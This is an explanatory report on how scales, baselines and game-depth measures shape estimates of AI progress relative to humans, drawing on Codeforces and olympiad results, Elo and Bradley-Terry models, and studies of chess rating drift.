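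Poor reporting on the AI side can also distort crossing dates. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested one well behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of the papers they read in full gave the date of the test. If a paper reports that people beat AI after testing a weaker model, a better model may already have overtaken them, and a crossing date taken from the paper would then be too late.

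In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the convention that a problem counts as solved once an AI system working alone beats a human baseline, for which they cite Wei and colleagues. They argue that this convention steers developers toward replacing people, and that researchers should also measure how much better people do when they work with AI. They would still keep tests of AI on its own, so their objection is to the field's aims rather than to the accuracy of any baseline.

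### When experts are the right group

A select group can be the right baseline. Someone who wants to know when AI could replace or surpass chemists should compare it with chemists. Most adults would have to guess at GPQA's chemistry questions, so a system could outscore nearly all adults and still be far worse than a professional chemist. For the same reason, *TasteVal*'s experts suit a test of research judgment better than a sample of the general public would. Problems arise when someone treats a result against experts as a result against people in general, or the reverse.

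Even "expert" may be too broad a category. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR pays to attempt its tasks are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But when contractors like these worked on real problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, including one fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

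A model should manage that fix in about half of its attempts once its horizon reaches 5 minutes, going by the maintainer's time, or 81 minutes, going by the contractor's. The gap is four doublings, or about 28 months at the seven-month rate. In METR's small trial, the AI systems' results fit the contractors' times better. METR therefore describes a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. An employer could reasonably use that standard to decide whether AI can replace a freelancer, but it would overstate AI's ability to replace someone who already knows the code.

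## How does the choice of scale change the apparent speed?

Suppose an AI system gains 400 rating points every year. Its progress is a straight line when plotted as a rating, but a curve when plotted as a test score or as a percentile among people. The steep part can come in different years for test scores than for percentiles.

### One steady improvement on several scales

The Elo formula also works with problems in place of opponents. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) uses it this way to rate language models on programming problems. Each problem has a rating, and the expected score becomes the chance of solving it. A system solves half of the problems that share its rating, 10% of those about 382 points above it, and 90% of those about 382 points below. If every question on a test has the same rating, raising the score from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 763 points, or 1.9 years at 400 points a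 year. Going from 1% to 10% takes about one more year, as does going from 90% to 99%.

The table shows such a system over six years. Every question on the test is rated 2400. The comparison group is 100,000 people whose ratings are normally distributed, with a median of 1600 and a standard deviation of 400.

| Year | Rating | Test score | Percentile | People still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.01% | 2nd | 97,700 |
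| 1 | 1200 | 0.1% | 16th | 84,100 |
| 2 | 1600 | 1% | 50th | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2000 | 9% | 84th | 15,900 |
| 4 | 2400 | 50% | 98th | 2,300 |
| 5 | 2800 | 91% | 99.9th | 135 |
| 6 | 3200 | 99% | 99.997th | 3 |

Between years 1 and 3, the system overtakes about two-thirds of the group, but its test score stays below 10%. Over the next two years, the score climbs from 9% to 91% while the percentile rises by only 16 points. Someone with only the test scores would date a burst of progress two years later than someone with only the percentiles, although there was no burst.

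Tests with a wider range of question difficulty give a gentler curve. If the questions' difficulty ratings were spread evenly from 800 to 3200, the score would rise by about 16 percentage points a year through the middle of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each test its own slope to allow for this, and notes that real test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time.

A pass mark has the opposite effect. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60. A system with a 50% chance on each question passes about 3% of the time, and one with a 70% chance passes about 99% of the time. The system in the table goes from 50% to 70% in under five months, so anyone who recorded only passes and fails would see a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a threshold can make a smooth change in an underlying score look abrupt.

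Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that all-or-nothing metrics produce the jumps and continuous ones produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes". But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a jump after rescoring two multiple-choice tests by the probability models gave the correct answer. The jump appeared once the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained the same way from different random starting points could show either a gradual trend or a jump, even on continuous measures.

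So some jumps are probably real, but they may not be sudden in calendar time, because these studies plot ability against prediction error or model size, not dates.

### OpenAI's ratings and percentiles on Codeforces

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports both a rating and a percentile on the contest site Codeforces for a series of OpenAI systems, so the two scales can be compared on real data. OpenAI simulated past contests and estimated each rating from how the system would have placed among the human entrants.

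| System | Rating | Percentile | Rating points gained | Percentile points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 450 | 51 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 415 | 27 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | 134 | 4 |
| o1-ioi with a filter | 2092 | 96th | 285 | 3 |
| o1-ioi with full selection | 2214 | 98th | 122 | 2 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 510 | 1.8 |

The step to o3 is the largest in rating points and the smallest in percentile points. Each percentile point corresponded to about 9 rating points in the first step and about 280 in the last.

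The ranking also depends on how the steps are divided. All three o1-ioi rows use the same model, a version of o1 with extra training in programming. They differ in how OpenAI chose which of the model's answers to submit. Merging them into one step would give a gain of 541 rating points, the largest of any step, and 9 percentile points.

The table doesn't show speed either, because it has no dates. OpenAI published the ratings of GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and the basic o1-ioi together in September 2024.

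Codeforces ratings are much more spread out at the top than in a normal distribution. A normal curve fitted to the first two rows has a median of about 1170 and puts the 99.8th percentile at about 2010, some 700 points below o3's actual rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) puts a rating of 1600 in the top 11% of active participants and 2400 in the top 1%. A system that rose from 1600 to 2400 would therefore pass only a tenth of active participants.

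Raw scores would change the apparent speed again, depending on the difficulty of the problems. On problems rated 800, the formula predicts that GPT-4o would solve 51%, o1-preview 93% and o1 99%, so progress would seem nearly over by o1-preview. On problems rated 2700, it predicts less than 1% for those three systems, 6% for o1-ioi with full selection and 53% for o3. A researcher using only those problems would conclude that little happened before o3.

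In OpenAI's results for individual problems, o3's score depends heavily on difficulty. With up to ten submissions per problem, it solved 37 of the 38 problems rated below 2000, 33 of the 40 rated from 2000 to 2900, and 3 of the 24 rated 3000 or higher.

Percentiles leave almost no room to show progress after o3. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for that system. This is 731 points above o3, a bigger gain than any in the table, but the percentile gain is at most 0.2 points. The 731-point difference is only approximate. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the test covered contests from April to October 2025, left out the easier problems and allowed one attempt at each remaining problem.

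### Points and percentiles at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for high school students. In 2024 and 2025 it had six problems worth up to 100 points each, with partial credit. OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points in 2024, which put it at the 49th percentile. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that in 2025 an OpenAI system ranked behind only five of the 330 contestants, at the 98th percentile. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025* gives the system's score as 533.29.

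| Year | System | Score out of 600 | Gold medal threshold | Standing against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI (o1-ioi) | 213 | 359.71 | 49th percentile |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 | 438.30 | 6th, or 98th percentile |
| 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 | 361.12 | 1st |

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's percentile doubled, while its score rose by a factor of 2.5. Neither ratio means that the second system was that many times as good.

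The points also changed in value, because each year has new problems. About one contestant in twelve gets a gold medal, so the gold threshold marks roughly the same standing every year. According to the International Olympiad in Informatics, the threshold was 359.71 in 2024 and 438.30 in 2025. Relative to it, OpenAI went from 147 points below to 95 above, a gain of 242 points, compared with 320 in raw score.

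*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 535.4 at IOI 2026, only two points more than OpenAI's system scored in 2025. The NVIDIA system beat every contestant, whereas OpenAI's had not, because the top human score fell from 591.23 in 2025 to 498.27 in 2026.

Points from a single year are easier to compare. OpenAI found that o1-ioi would have scored 362.14 at the 2024 IOI if it could have made 10,000 submissions per problem, 149 points more than it scored with the permitted 50. That would have earned gold, which only 34 of the 362 contestants won, so the extra points would have lifted the system from the 49th percentile to about the 91st. Another 238 points would have given it a perfect score but raised it by at most 9 more percentile points.

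Percentiles from the two competitions don't match. With its full selection method, o1-ioi was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but at the 49th at the olympiad. Countries send their best students to the olympiad, so skill levels that few Codeforces users reach are common there. A post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my* puts the median gold medalist's Codeforces rating at 2469, which is in the site's top 1%.

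### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale ranks systems from worse to better, but the size of the gap between two systems has no meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Romero and colleagues point out that people built such scales by agreeing on reference points, like the freezing and boiling of water.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ordinal from interval scales by which changes preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale can be stretched or squeezed anywhere, as long as the order stays the same. An interval scale allows only changes to its zero point and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

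Speed is a difference divided by a time, so measuring it requires an interval scale. Percentiles are only an ordinal measure of skill, since equal steps in percentile can be unequal steps in skill. If AI progress appears to slow after the 90th percentile, the reason may just be that few people are that skilled.

A crossing time depends only on the dates when AI passed the two anchors, and stretching the scale between them doesn't change either date. An ordinal scale is therefore enough, provided it can tell systems apart at both anchors. In the six-year example, the test couldn't show when AI reached the median person's level, because a system at that level scored only 1%.

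An interval scale is needed again when someone estimates a missing date by assuming steady progress, which is how the rough date of 1973 was estimated for a computer at the level of an average chess player.

Elo ratings have a better claim to being an interval scale than percentiles do. If the model holds, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76% at any level. But equal odds of winning are only one definition of an equal step. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a disagreement about this in test theory. Some researchers regard odds, or their logarithm, as a meaningful unit, while others reply that any order-preserving rescaling of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model.

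The same progress can look steady in Elo ratings and explosive in Bradley-Terry strengths. A system that gains 400 Elo points a year multiplies its Bradley-Terry strength by ten each year, or by a million over six years. The two scales give the same predictions, so no set of results could show which description is right.

Equal rating gaps also needn't take equal effort or reflect equal gains in understanding. The additional training that turned o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating by 134 points. Filtering out solutions that failed a problem's public tests raised it by another 285 points, although this taught the model nothing about programming.

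### Choosing a scale for the question

Percentiles suit questions about how many people AI has overtaken, such as when it became better than most people who enter programming contests. A raw score shows how much of a particular set of work a system can do, which is what an employer with similar tasks would want to know. Raw scores are a poor guide over long periods because, as Romero and colleagues note, a human baseline on one test is of little use once a harder test replaces it. A rating predicts how a system would do against a particular opponent or problem. Ratings also let us compare gains at different levels, if we count equal odds as equal steps.

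The error rate is more useful than the score to someone who has to find and fix mistakes. When a system improves from 91% to 99%, its score rises by less than a tenth, but its errors fall from 9 in 100 to 1 in 100. The error rate is almost useless when scores are very low, because a tenfold improvement from 0.1% to 1% only reduces it from 99.9% to 99%.

Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so scores of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and 90% (odds of 9 to 1) are equally far from the middle. In the six-year example, the odds of solving a question grow tenfold every year, so the log-odds rise in a straight line, as the rating does. Log-odds are therefore a good choice for extending a trend, including one from a test that systems still mostly fail.

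However, log-odds depend heavily on a few questions when scores are close to 0% or 100%. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 0.1% is a single correct answer, so one lucky guess would double the odds. Near the top, errors in the answer key limit the score. If 1% of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 99%, so the odds level off at 99 to 1 as systems improve.

Rank from the top shows how close AI is to the champion more clearly than a percentile does. OpenAI estimated that o3 would be among the top 200 active participants on Codeforces. If Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 is comparable with human ratings, it would have been seventh on Codeforces' list in May 2026, behind six people rated between 3470 and 3792. The two models' percentiles would be almost the same.

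Once a system comes first, its rank can't improve, even if its score does. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system won another programming contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, with 8,300 points, and that the best human finalist scored 4,300. The system would also have ranked first with 4,301 points.

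## Can skill ranges be compared from one game to another?

A 200-point Elo lead predicts the same expected score in any game that fits the model, so people may compare skill ranges across games and say that AI moved faster in the game where it gained more points per year. These comparisons often use game depth, the number of skill levels between novice and champion, where players at each level beat those one level below at a stated rate. But published depths for Go alone differ by a factor of three.

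### Chains of players

Bill Robertie, twice world backgammon champion, wanted a way to compare games of skill with games of chance. In The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), he starts with the best player in the world, finds a second player whom the best beats 75% of the time, then a third whom the second beats 75% of the time, and so on down to an absolute beginner. The number of gaps between players in this chain is the game's "complexity number". Bray's *Backgammon*, a newspaper column about the same idea, gives the winning rate as 70 to 75%.

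Robertie puts chess at about 14 skill levels, since ratings run from roughly zero for a complete beginner to 2800 for the champion, and a player who scores 75% against another is rated about 200 points higher. He calls his figures for other games rough and says he has real experience only of chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em poker, so his figure of 40 for Go is an outsider's estimate.

Robertie's article is probably from about 1992, not 1980 as later papers have it. It first appeared in volume 2 of the magazine *Inside Backgammon*. According to The Gammon Press' *Inside Backgammon 1993*, the magazine began in 1991 and volume 3 came out in 1993.

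László Mérő's 1990 book *Ways of Thinking* also counts 75% steps, but starts from a typical adult beginner. In *The New Chess World Champion*, Regan (2014) gives Mérő's depths, partly from memory, as 11 for chess, 14 for shogi (Japanese chess) and 25 for Go. The chess figure assumes a beginner rated 600 and a champion rated 2800. It is three levels lower than Robertie's only because Robertie's beginner is 600 points weaker.

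### How the threshold sets the count

Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, define depth formally, with a lower threshold. For a stated set of players, depth is the length of the longest chain in which each player beats the next at least 60% of the time. They also define a game's playing-level complexity as the Elo difference between the strongest and weakest players in the set.

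The Elo formula connects the two measures. A winning chance of p corresponds to a lead of

400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

points, so a 60% step is about 70 points. Dividing the Elo range by 70 gives the number of steps.

| Game | Robertie | Mérő, as Regan recalls | Cauwet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | 25 | at least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | 11 | at least 16 |
| Shogi | | 14 | at least 11 |
| Checkers | 8 | 10 | at least 8 |
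| Backgammon | 8 | 10 | at least 4 |
| Poker | 8 | | at least 1 |

Several figures in the last column don't follow from the 60% definition. For Go on a small 9×9 board, Cauwet and colleagues report a range of about 2,200 points and a depth of 14. At a 60% winning rate per level, 2,200 points would make about 31 levels. A depth of 14 requires levels about 157 points wide, which corresponds to a winning rate of 71%. Their 2,300 points for chess would make 32 levels at 60%, twice the 16 they report. But they do use 60% for a variant of Chinese chess with hidden pieces, where a range of 271 points gives a depth of 3.84.

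The table below divides the same 2,200 points into levels at different thresholds.

| Winning rate per level | Elo points per level | Levels in 2,200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 31 |
| 70% | 147 | 15 |
| 75% | 191 | 12 |
| 80% | 241 | 9 |
| 90% | 382 | 6 |

If the range is 2,800 points, even the difference between 70% and 75% in Bray's wording would change the depth of chess from 19 to about 15.

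The choice of threshold wouldn't affect the ratios between games if every game used the same one, but mixing thresholds changes them. Cauwet and colleagues give Go 40 levels and chess 16, which would make Go two and a half times as deep. Their figure for Go is roughly consistent with a 60% threshold, though, and chess has 32 levels at that threshold, so Go would be only about a quarter deeper.

Cauwet and colleagues based their estimate for Go on a count by S. Ravera, posted on a French Go mailing list. Ravera found 13 classes of player at a 75% threshold. They multiplied this by 2.7, the ratio of a 75% step to a 60% step, to get 35. They then raised the figure to 40, partly because Ravera had used only whole Go ranks, and said this agreed with Robertie's figure. But Robertie's 40 levels are 75% steps, which would cover about 7,600 Elo points, while 40 steps of 60% cover only about 2,800.

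Ravera's count also shows that points on a rating list may not be Elo points. The European Go Database sets neighboring amateur ranks 100 points apart, from 100 at 20 kyu to 2100 at 1 dan. According to Ravera, a weak player needs a 400-point lead for a 75% chance of winning, but a strong amateur needs only 100 points. A program that gained 100 points a year would rise a quarter of a level per year at the bottom of the list and a whole level near the top.

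### What counts as one game

The number of levels also depends on whether players compete over a single game or a longer match. Suppose A has a 60% chance of beating B in each game, with no draws. A then wins a best-of-eleven match about 75% of the time. Although their skill is the same in both cases, ratings based on single games will put the players 70 points apart, while ratings based on matches will put them 194 points apart.

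| Format | A's chance of winning | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| One game | 60% | 70 |
| Best of 3 | 65% | 106 |
| Best of 5 | 68% | 133 |
| Best of 11 | 75% | 194 |

If a game's skill range has 31 steps, and a player one step above another wins 60% of single games between them, that player would win 75% of best-of-eleven matches. With a level defined as a 75% win rate, the game would have about 12 levels when rated on single games and 31 when rated on matches.

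*Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2021) shows that small Elo gaps grow by a factor of 1.5 in best-of-three matches and 1.875 in best-of-five matches. The factor changes slightly for larger gaps. With three or more players, no new set of ratings can reproduce all the match probabilities exactly, so converting between formats is only approximate.

Backgammon players already face this problem because their matches vary in length. The usual online rating formula gives a player with a 200-point rating lead a 56% chance of winning a one-point match, but a 76% chance in a match to 25 points. By this formula, the rating lead needed for a 75% chance of winning (a 75% step) is five times as large in a one-point match as in a 25-point match. Robertie's eight levels of backgammon are based on 25-point matches. In one-point matches, the same players would span fewer than two levels.

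Robertie chose 25-point matches because they take about as long as a tournament chess game, four to five hours. He suggests comparing other games over the same length of time, for example with a best-of-five series in Scrabble. This gives the comparison a rule, but the four to five hours is a convention borrowed from chess. A reader who commented on Regan's essay applied a similar rule to tennis and concluded that it was about as deep as Go.

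Draws also complicate the comparison because a draw counts as half a win and so brings ratings closer together. Regan reports that well over half of top-level chess games are drawn, compared with under 2% in shogi. If a human rated 2800 draws one game in 50 against a program and loses the rest, the human scores 1%, which limits the program's rating to about 3600. An equally dominant shogi program could have a much larger rating lead simply because shogi games are harder to draw.

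### Luck and trivial contests

*Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a forum discussion on LessWrong, uses two invented games to show why depth may not measure how much there is to learn. In deca-chess, two people play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more of them wins the match. In coin-chess, the players flip a three-sided coin. One side gives the win to the first player, another gives it to the second, and the third means they play a game of chess to decide. Both games require exactly the same knowledge as chess, but deca-chess has more depth than chess and coin-chess has less.

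A perfect player beats a hopeless one only two-thirds of the time at coin-chess, so at a 75% threshold the game has no levels. At a 60% threshold, the stronger player needs an 80% chance of winning the chess game, since 1/3 + 0.8/3 = 0.6. That takes a lead of 241 chess points, compared with 70 in ordinary chess, so a range of 2,200 points contains 9 levels instead of 31.

Regan makes similar objections about coin flips and the choice of unit in tennis. He considers them irrelevant to most board games, but not to games such as backgammon, which involve chance and use matches of different lengths.

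Contests without strategy can be extremely deep. A commenter in the *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* discussion points out that a game won by the taller person has a depth of 7 billion if height is measured accurately enough. Cauwet and colleagues raise the same objection with contests over who was born first or who has the longest right foot.

Cauwet and colleagues also show that Go becomes absurdly deep if any kind of player is allowed. Each player could have a number, signal it on the board with its first moves, and resign on seeing that the opponent's number is lower. If those moves can signal b bits, 2^b such players can form a chain, so 20 bits are enough for more than a million levels, even if none of the players is good at Go. They conclude that depth makes no sense without restrictions on the set of players.

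Their experiments with real programs show how much a game's Elo range can depend on the set of players. They compared 9×9 Go with Killall-Go, in which White wins by keeping at least one stone alive. The players were versions of one program that differed in how many simulated games they ran before each move. With five versions, the range was 275 points for Killall-Go (with a four-stone handicap) and 253 for Go, which would suggest that the games are about equally deep. With fifteen, it was 1,382 for Killall-Go and 349 for Go, which would suggest that Killall-Go is about four times as deep.

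The original post in the LessWrong discussion proposes measuring depth in units of effort. Each player would play some matches half-heartedly and others as well as possible, with enough rounds per match to even out luck. The gap between half-hearted and best play would be the unit, and a game's depth would be the number of these units between the worst and best players. Chess, deca-chess and coin-chess would then have the same depth. The height contest would still be extremely deep, because people differ a lot in height but can do little to change their own. The proposal also needs data from players who deliberately hold back, which ordinary game records don't supply.

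### Separating luck from depth

Jerdee and Newman deal with luck by adding two parameters to the Bradley-Terry model. Their probability that one player beats another is

P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

where s is the difference between the two players' skill scores. The luck parameter, α, is the share of games that pure chance decides, and the remaining games follow a Bradley-Terry curve. However strong a player is, the winning chance can't rise above 1 − α/2. Coin-chess would have an α of two-thirds and the same β as ordinary chess, so with enough data the model would recognize the two as equally deep. It wouldn't do the same for deca-chess, since a longer match makes the curve steeper and raises β.

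The depth parameter, β, measures how steeply the chance of winning rises with skill. Jerdee and Newman scale the scores so that a typical pair of players is one unit apart. If luck plays no part and β times the difference in scores is 1, the stronger player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 1/e), or 73%. If a difference of that size counts as one level, β is the number of levels between a typical pair. One level is about 174 Elo points.

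| Competition | Depth, typical pair (β) | Levels, best to worst | Luck (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.68 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| Basketball | 1.01 | 3.7 | 0.13 |
| Chess | 1.17 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | 1.44 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Soccer | 1.73 | 5.0 | 0.04 |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee (video game) | 1.77 | 5.1 | 0.07 |

These figures depend on which players were sampled, so they don't mean that Super Smash Bros. is a deeper game than chess. The chess data come from online games in 2016. Jerdee and Newman kept only people who had played at least 200 games, which removes most beginners, then sampled 5% of those left. The range from best to worst is 4.2 levels, or about 730 Elo points, a third of Mérő's range from 600 to 2800. The Scrabble and Super Smash Bros. data come from tournaments, so they leave out most casual players too.

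Jerdee and Newman use a typical pair because the gap between the best and worst players tends to grow with the number of players sampled. But the typical gap still depends on who competes. If players' Elo ratings have a standard deviation of 400, a typical pair is about 566 points apart (400 times the square root of 2), and β is 3.3. In an elite group with a standard deviation of 100, β is 0.8. Because β can differ between groups playing by the same rules, Jerdee and Newman call it the "depth of competition", not the depth of the game.

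The same thing happens in professional sports. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) puts all National Football League (NFL) teams within about two 75% steps, from roughly 1300 to just over 1700. That range excludes novices, so it can't be compared with the 11 steps from adult beginner to champion in chess.

The treatment of draws also affects the comparison. Jerdee and Newman dropped all draws from the chess and soccer data. If a player wins 60 games, draws 20 and loses 20, the score is 70%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 147 points. Without the draws, the score is 75% and the lead is 191 points.

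The luck estimates for games are uncertain. When most matches are fairly even, a shallow competition and one with a lot of luck produce similar results, and Jerdee and Newman couldn't rule out zero luck in any of the sports and games. Ignoring luck can still cause large errors in other data. In their data on dominance contests among mice, the estimated depth falls from 26.5 to 2.1 if they assume no luck (α = 0).

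A simpler measure is the spread of the fitted ratings. The more skill affects results, the further apart a standard Bradley-Terry fit places the players. Jerdee and Newman found that the standard deviation of these ratings tracked their estimates of depth without luck quite well. It was 0.64 for Scrabble, 0.91 for chess and 1.10 for Super Smash Bros. However, a small spread could mean either that the game involves a lot of luck or that the players are evenly matched.

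*Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking* (Banerjee, De and colleagues, 2024) compares win rates at different levels of experience in chess and in rummy, Ludo and Teen Patti, three card and board games popular in India. This comparison directly tests whether practice helps, as it wouldn't in a height contest. It doesn't give a number of levels from novice to champion.

### Points per year and levels per year

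Rating points gained per year are a poor way to compare AI progress in two games unless both sets of ratings come from similar contests. If the ratings are based on single games in one case and best-of-three matches in the other, the same improvement could appear as 100 points a year in the first and about 150 in the second.

Combining games into one rating doesn't solve the problem. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes a leaderboard for language models that play ten games, including chess, poker and a word game. Because the results come on "incompatible per-game scales", the leaderboard reduces each result to a win, draw or loss, gives each game equal total weight, and fits one Bradley-Terry model to everything. Suppose one model beats another 90% of the time in one game and 50% in a second. Its pooled winning rate is 70%, which gives it a lead of 147 points,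 even though its leads in the separate games are 382 and 0. Pooling is a reasonable way to rank models, but a gain of 50 points could come from a large improvement in one game or small ones in all ten.

Levels per year is a better unit than points per year because it removes the effect of how federations number their ratings, such as the European Go list's use of 100 points per rank. But the threshold, the length of a contest, the amount of luck and the choice of players still affect the result.

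Chess and Go show how much uncertainty remains. Chess has about 10.7 levels between a beginner rated 800 and Kasparov at 2851, using a 75% threshold. AI crossed them in 49 years, or 0.22 levels a year. AI took between 30 and 49 years to cross the range in Go. The table uses three estimates of Go's depth, all at 75%. Ravera's 13 classes have 12 steps between them.

| Steps in Go | Levels per year over 49 years | Levels per year over 30 years |
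|---|---|---|
| 12 (Ravera) | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 25 (Mérő) | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 40 (Robertie) | 0.82 | 1.33 |

So AI's progress in Go was between about one and six times as fast as in chess. Most of that spread comes from the depth estimates, since the uncertain start date accounts for a factor of only 1.6. Ravera's estimate is probably too low for a full crossing, because it starts at 20 kyu, while beginners start at 30 kyu.

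Levels per year also worked badly for forecasting one game from another. In December 2014, Regan observed that shogi's 14 levels would correspond to a chess rating of 3400. The best chess programs were then at about 3300, and humans were still barely ahead of computers at shogi, so the comparison of depths seemed to hold. Go had 11 more levels. At nine years per level, roughly the recent pace in chess, computers would have needed another 99 years. Regan warned against relying on that figure because better algorithms can produce sudden jumps, and he noted that neural networks had just produced one in Go. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player less than three years later.

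Crossing time is more useful than levels per year for comparing games, provided that the two anchors mean the same thing in both, because gaps between people are weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better program. In chess, Go and backgammon, we can identify a beginner who has just learned the rules and the reigning champion without deciding how many levels lie between them. Levels are more useful within one game, where the contest and the threshold can stay fixed. For example, University at Buffalo puts the best chess programs four 75% steps above the best humans, compared with the 11 steps from adult beginner to champion.

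## Have chess ratings meant the same thing over time?

The 2006 end date for chess comes from comparing a program's rating that year with a rating Kasparov reached in 1999. This assumes that a given rating represented the same skill in both years. Rating drift is a change over time in the skill that a given rating represents. It is called inflation if the skill falls and deflation if it rises.

### How a rating pool drifts

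Games between players with the same K factor move points from one to the other but don't create any, so the total changes only when players join or leave.

Suppose a pool contains three adults rated 1800 whose play never changes. A junior joins at 1400, which is accurate at the time, and then becomes as good as the adults. The four equal players now share 6,800 points, so after enough games they will all be rated about 1700. Each adult has lost 100 points without playing any worse. If one of the four retires and a second junior joins at 1400 and improves in the same way, the ratings settle at about 1625.

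FIDE limits this effect by giving most juniors a higher K. If the first junior has a K of 40 and the adults have 20, the junior gains two points for every point an adult loses, and the pool settles at about 1743, so each adult still loses about 57 points. The player Douglas Bryson points out that a higher K doesn't help when two juniors play each other (quoted in Sonas 2023, *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report for FIDE). If both have improved equally, they only swap points and both stay underrated.

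Conversely, ratings inflate when a player joins with too high a rating, or declines and retires with a lower rating than they started with, because the points they lose go to other players.

Ratings can also deflate without newcomers. If everyone in a pool improves by the same amount, their results against each other stay the same, so their ratings do too, but each rating now represents more skill.

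The rating floor, the lowest rating a federation will publish, affects how much players improve after they join the rating list. *The Elo ratings* (Voigt, 2021) reports that FIDE's floor was 2205 until 1993, when it fell to 2005. It then fell to 1800 in 2001, 1600 in 2004, 1400 in 2006 and eventually 1000. Players used to do most of their improving before they joined the list, but with the lower floors many children joined early and took points from other rated players as they improved.

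### Judging the moves instead of the results

Game results can't reveal a drift that affects the whole pool equally. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, judged players by their moves instead. They collected over 6,000 games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09, most of them between players whose ratings were both within 10 points of a round hundred, such as 2400. The chess program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game.

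Regan and Haworth then fitted a model of how people choose moves. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the best one, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is already ahead or behind. Each move gets a value

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and its probability is

p = (probability of the best move)^(1/y)

with the probabilities of all the moves adding up to 1. The parameter s is sensitivity, and a lower s means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. The parameter c is consistency, and a higher c means that the player makes fewer bad mistakes.

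Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, one of which loses about 1.7 pawns (δ = 1). With the parameters fitted to players rated 2500 in 2006–09 (s = 0.093, c = 0.499), the model predicts that they choose the bad move about 9% of the time. For players rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436), it predicts about 18%.

A later paper, *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, converts the two parameters into an intrinsic rating, which is a rating estimated from moves alone. They calculated the average error per move, E, that the model predicts on a fixed set of positions, and fitted a straight line:

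intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × E

For example, an expected error of 0.0624 pawns per move gives a rating of 2609. The table shows the intrinsic ratings of players who had the same published rating in different decades.

| Published rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
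| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |
| 2200 | | 2173 | 2192 |

If ratings had inflated, players of the 1970s would have outplayed later players with the same rating. They did at 2500 and 2600, but only by about 20 points. At 2300 and 2400, the later players were better by 47 and 29 points. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation and, if anything, some deflation. They didn't calculate margins of error, so differences this small could be due to chance. Even 47 points would move a crossing date by only about a year at the average rate at which chess programs improved.

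Regan and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole tournaments. They used Rybka to measure the average error per move in major events from 1971 onward, and grouped the events by the entrants' average rating. Within each group, the error stayed fairly constant over the decades. But in events with an average rating above 2650, the error fell somewhat after 1990, which suggests slight rating deflation.

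Because intrinsic ratings need only a record of the moves, they can also cover players who lived before Elo ratings existed.

| Player or event | Intrinsic rating |
|---|---|
| Howard Staunton, all major matches (mid-1800s) | 1940 |
| Paul Morphy, 59 most important games (mid-1800s) | 2344 |
| St. Petersburg finals, 1914 | 2575 |
| The Hague, 1948 | 2639 |
| Corus tournament, 2006 | 2735 |
| Bilbao, 2010 | 2906 |

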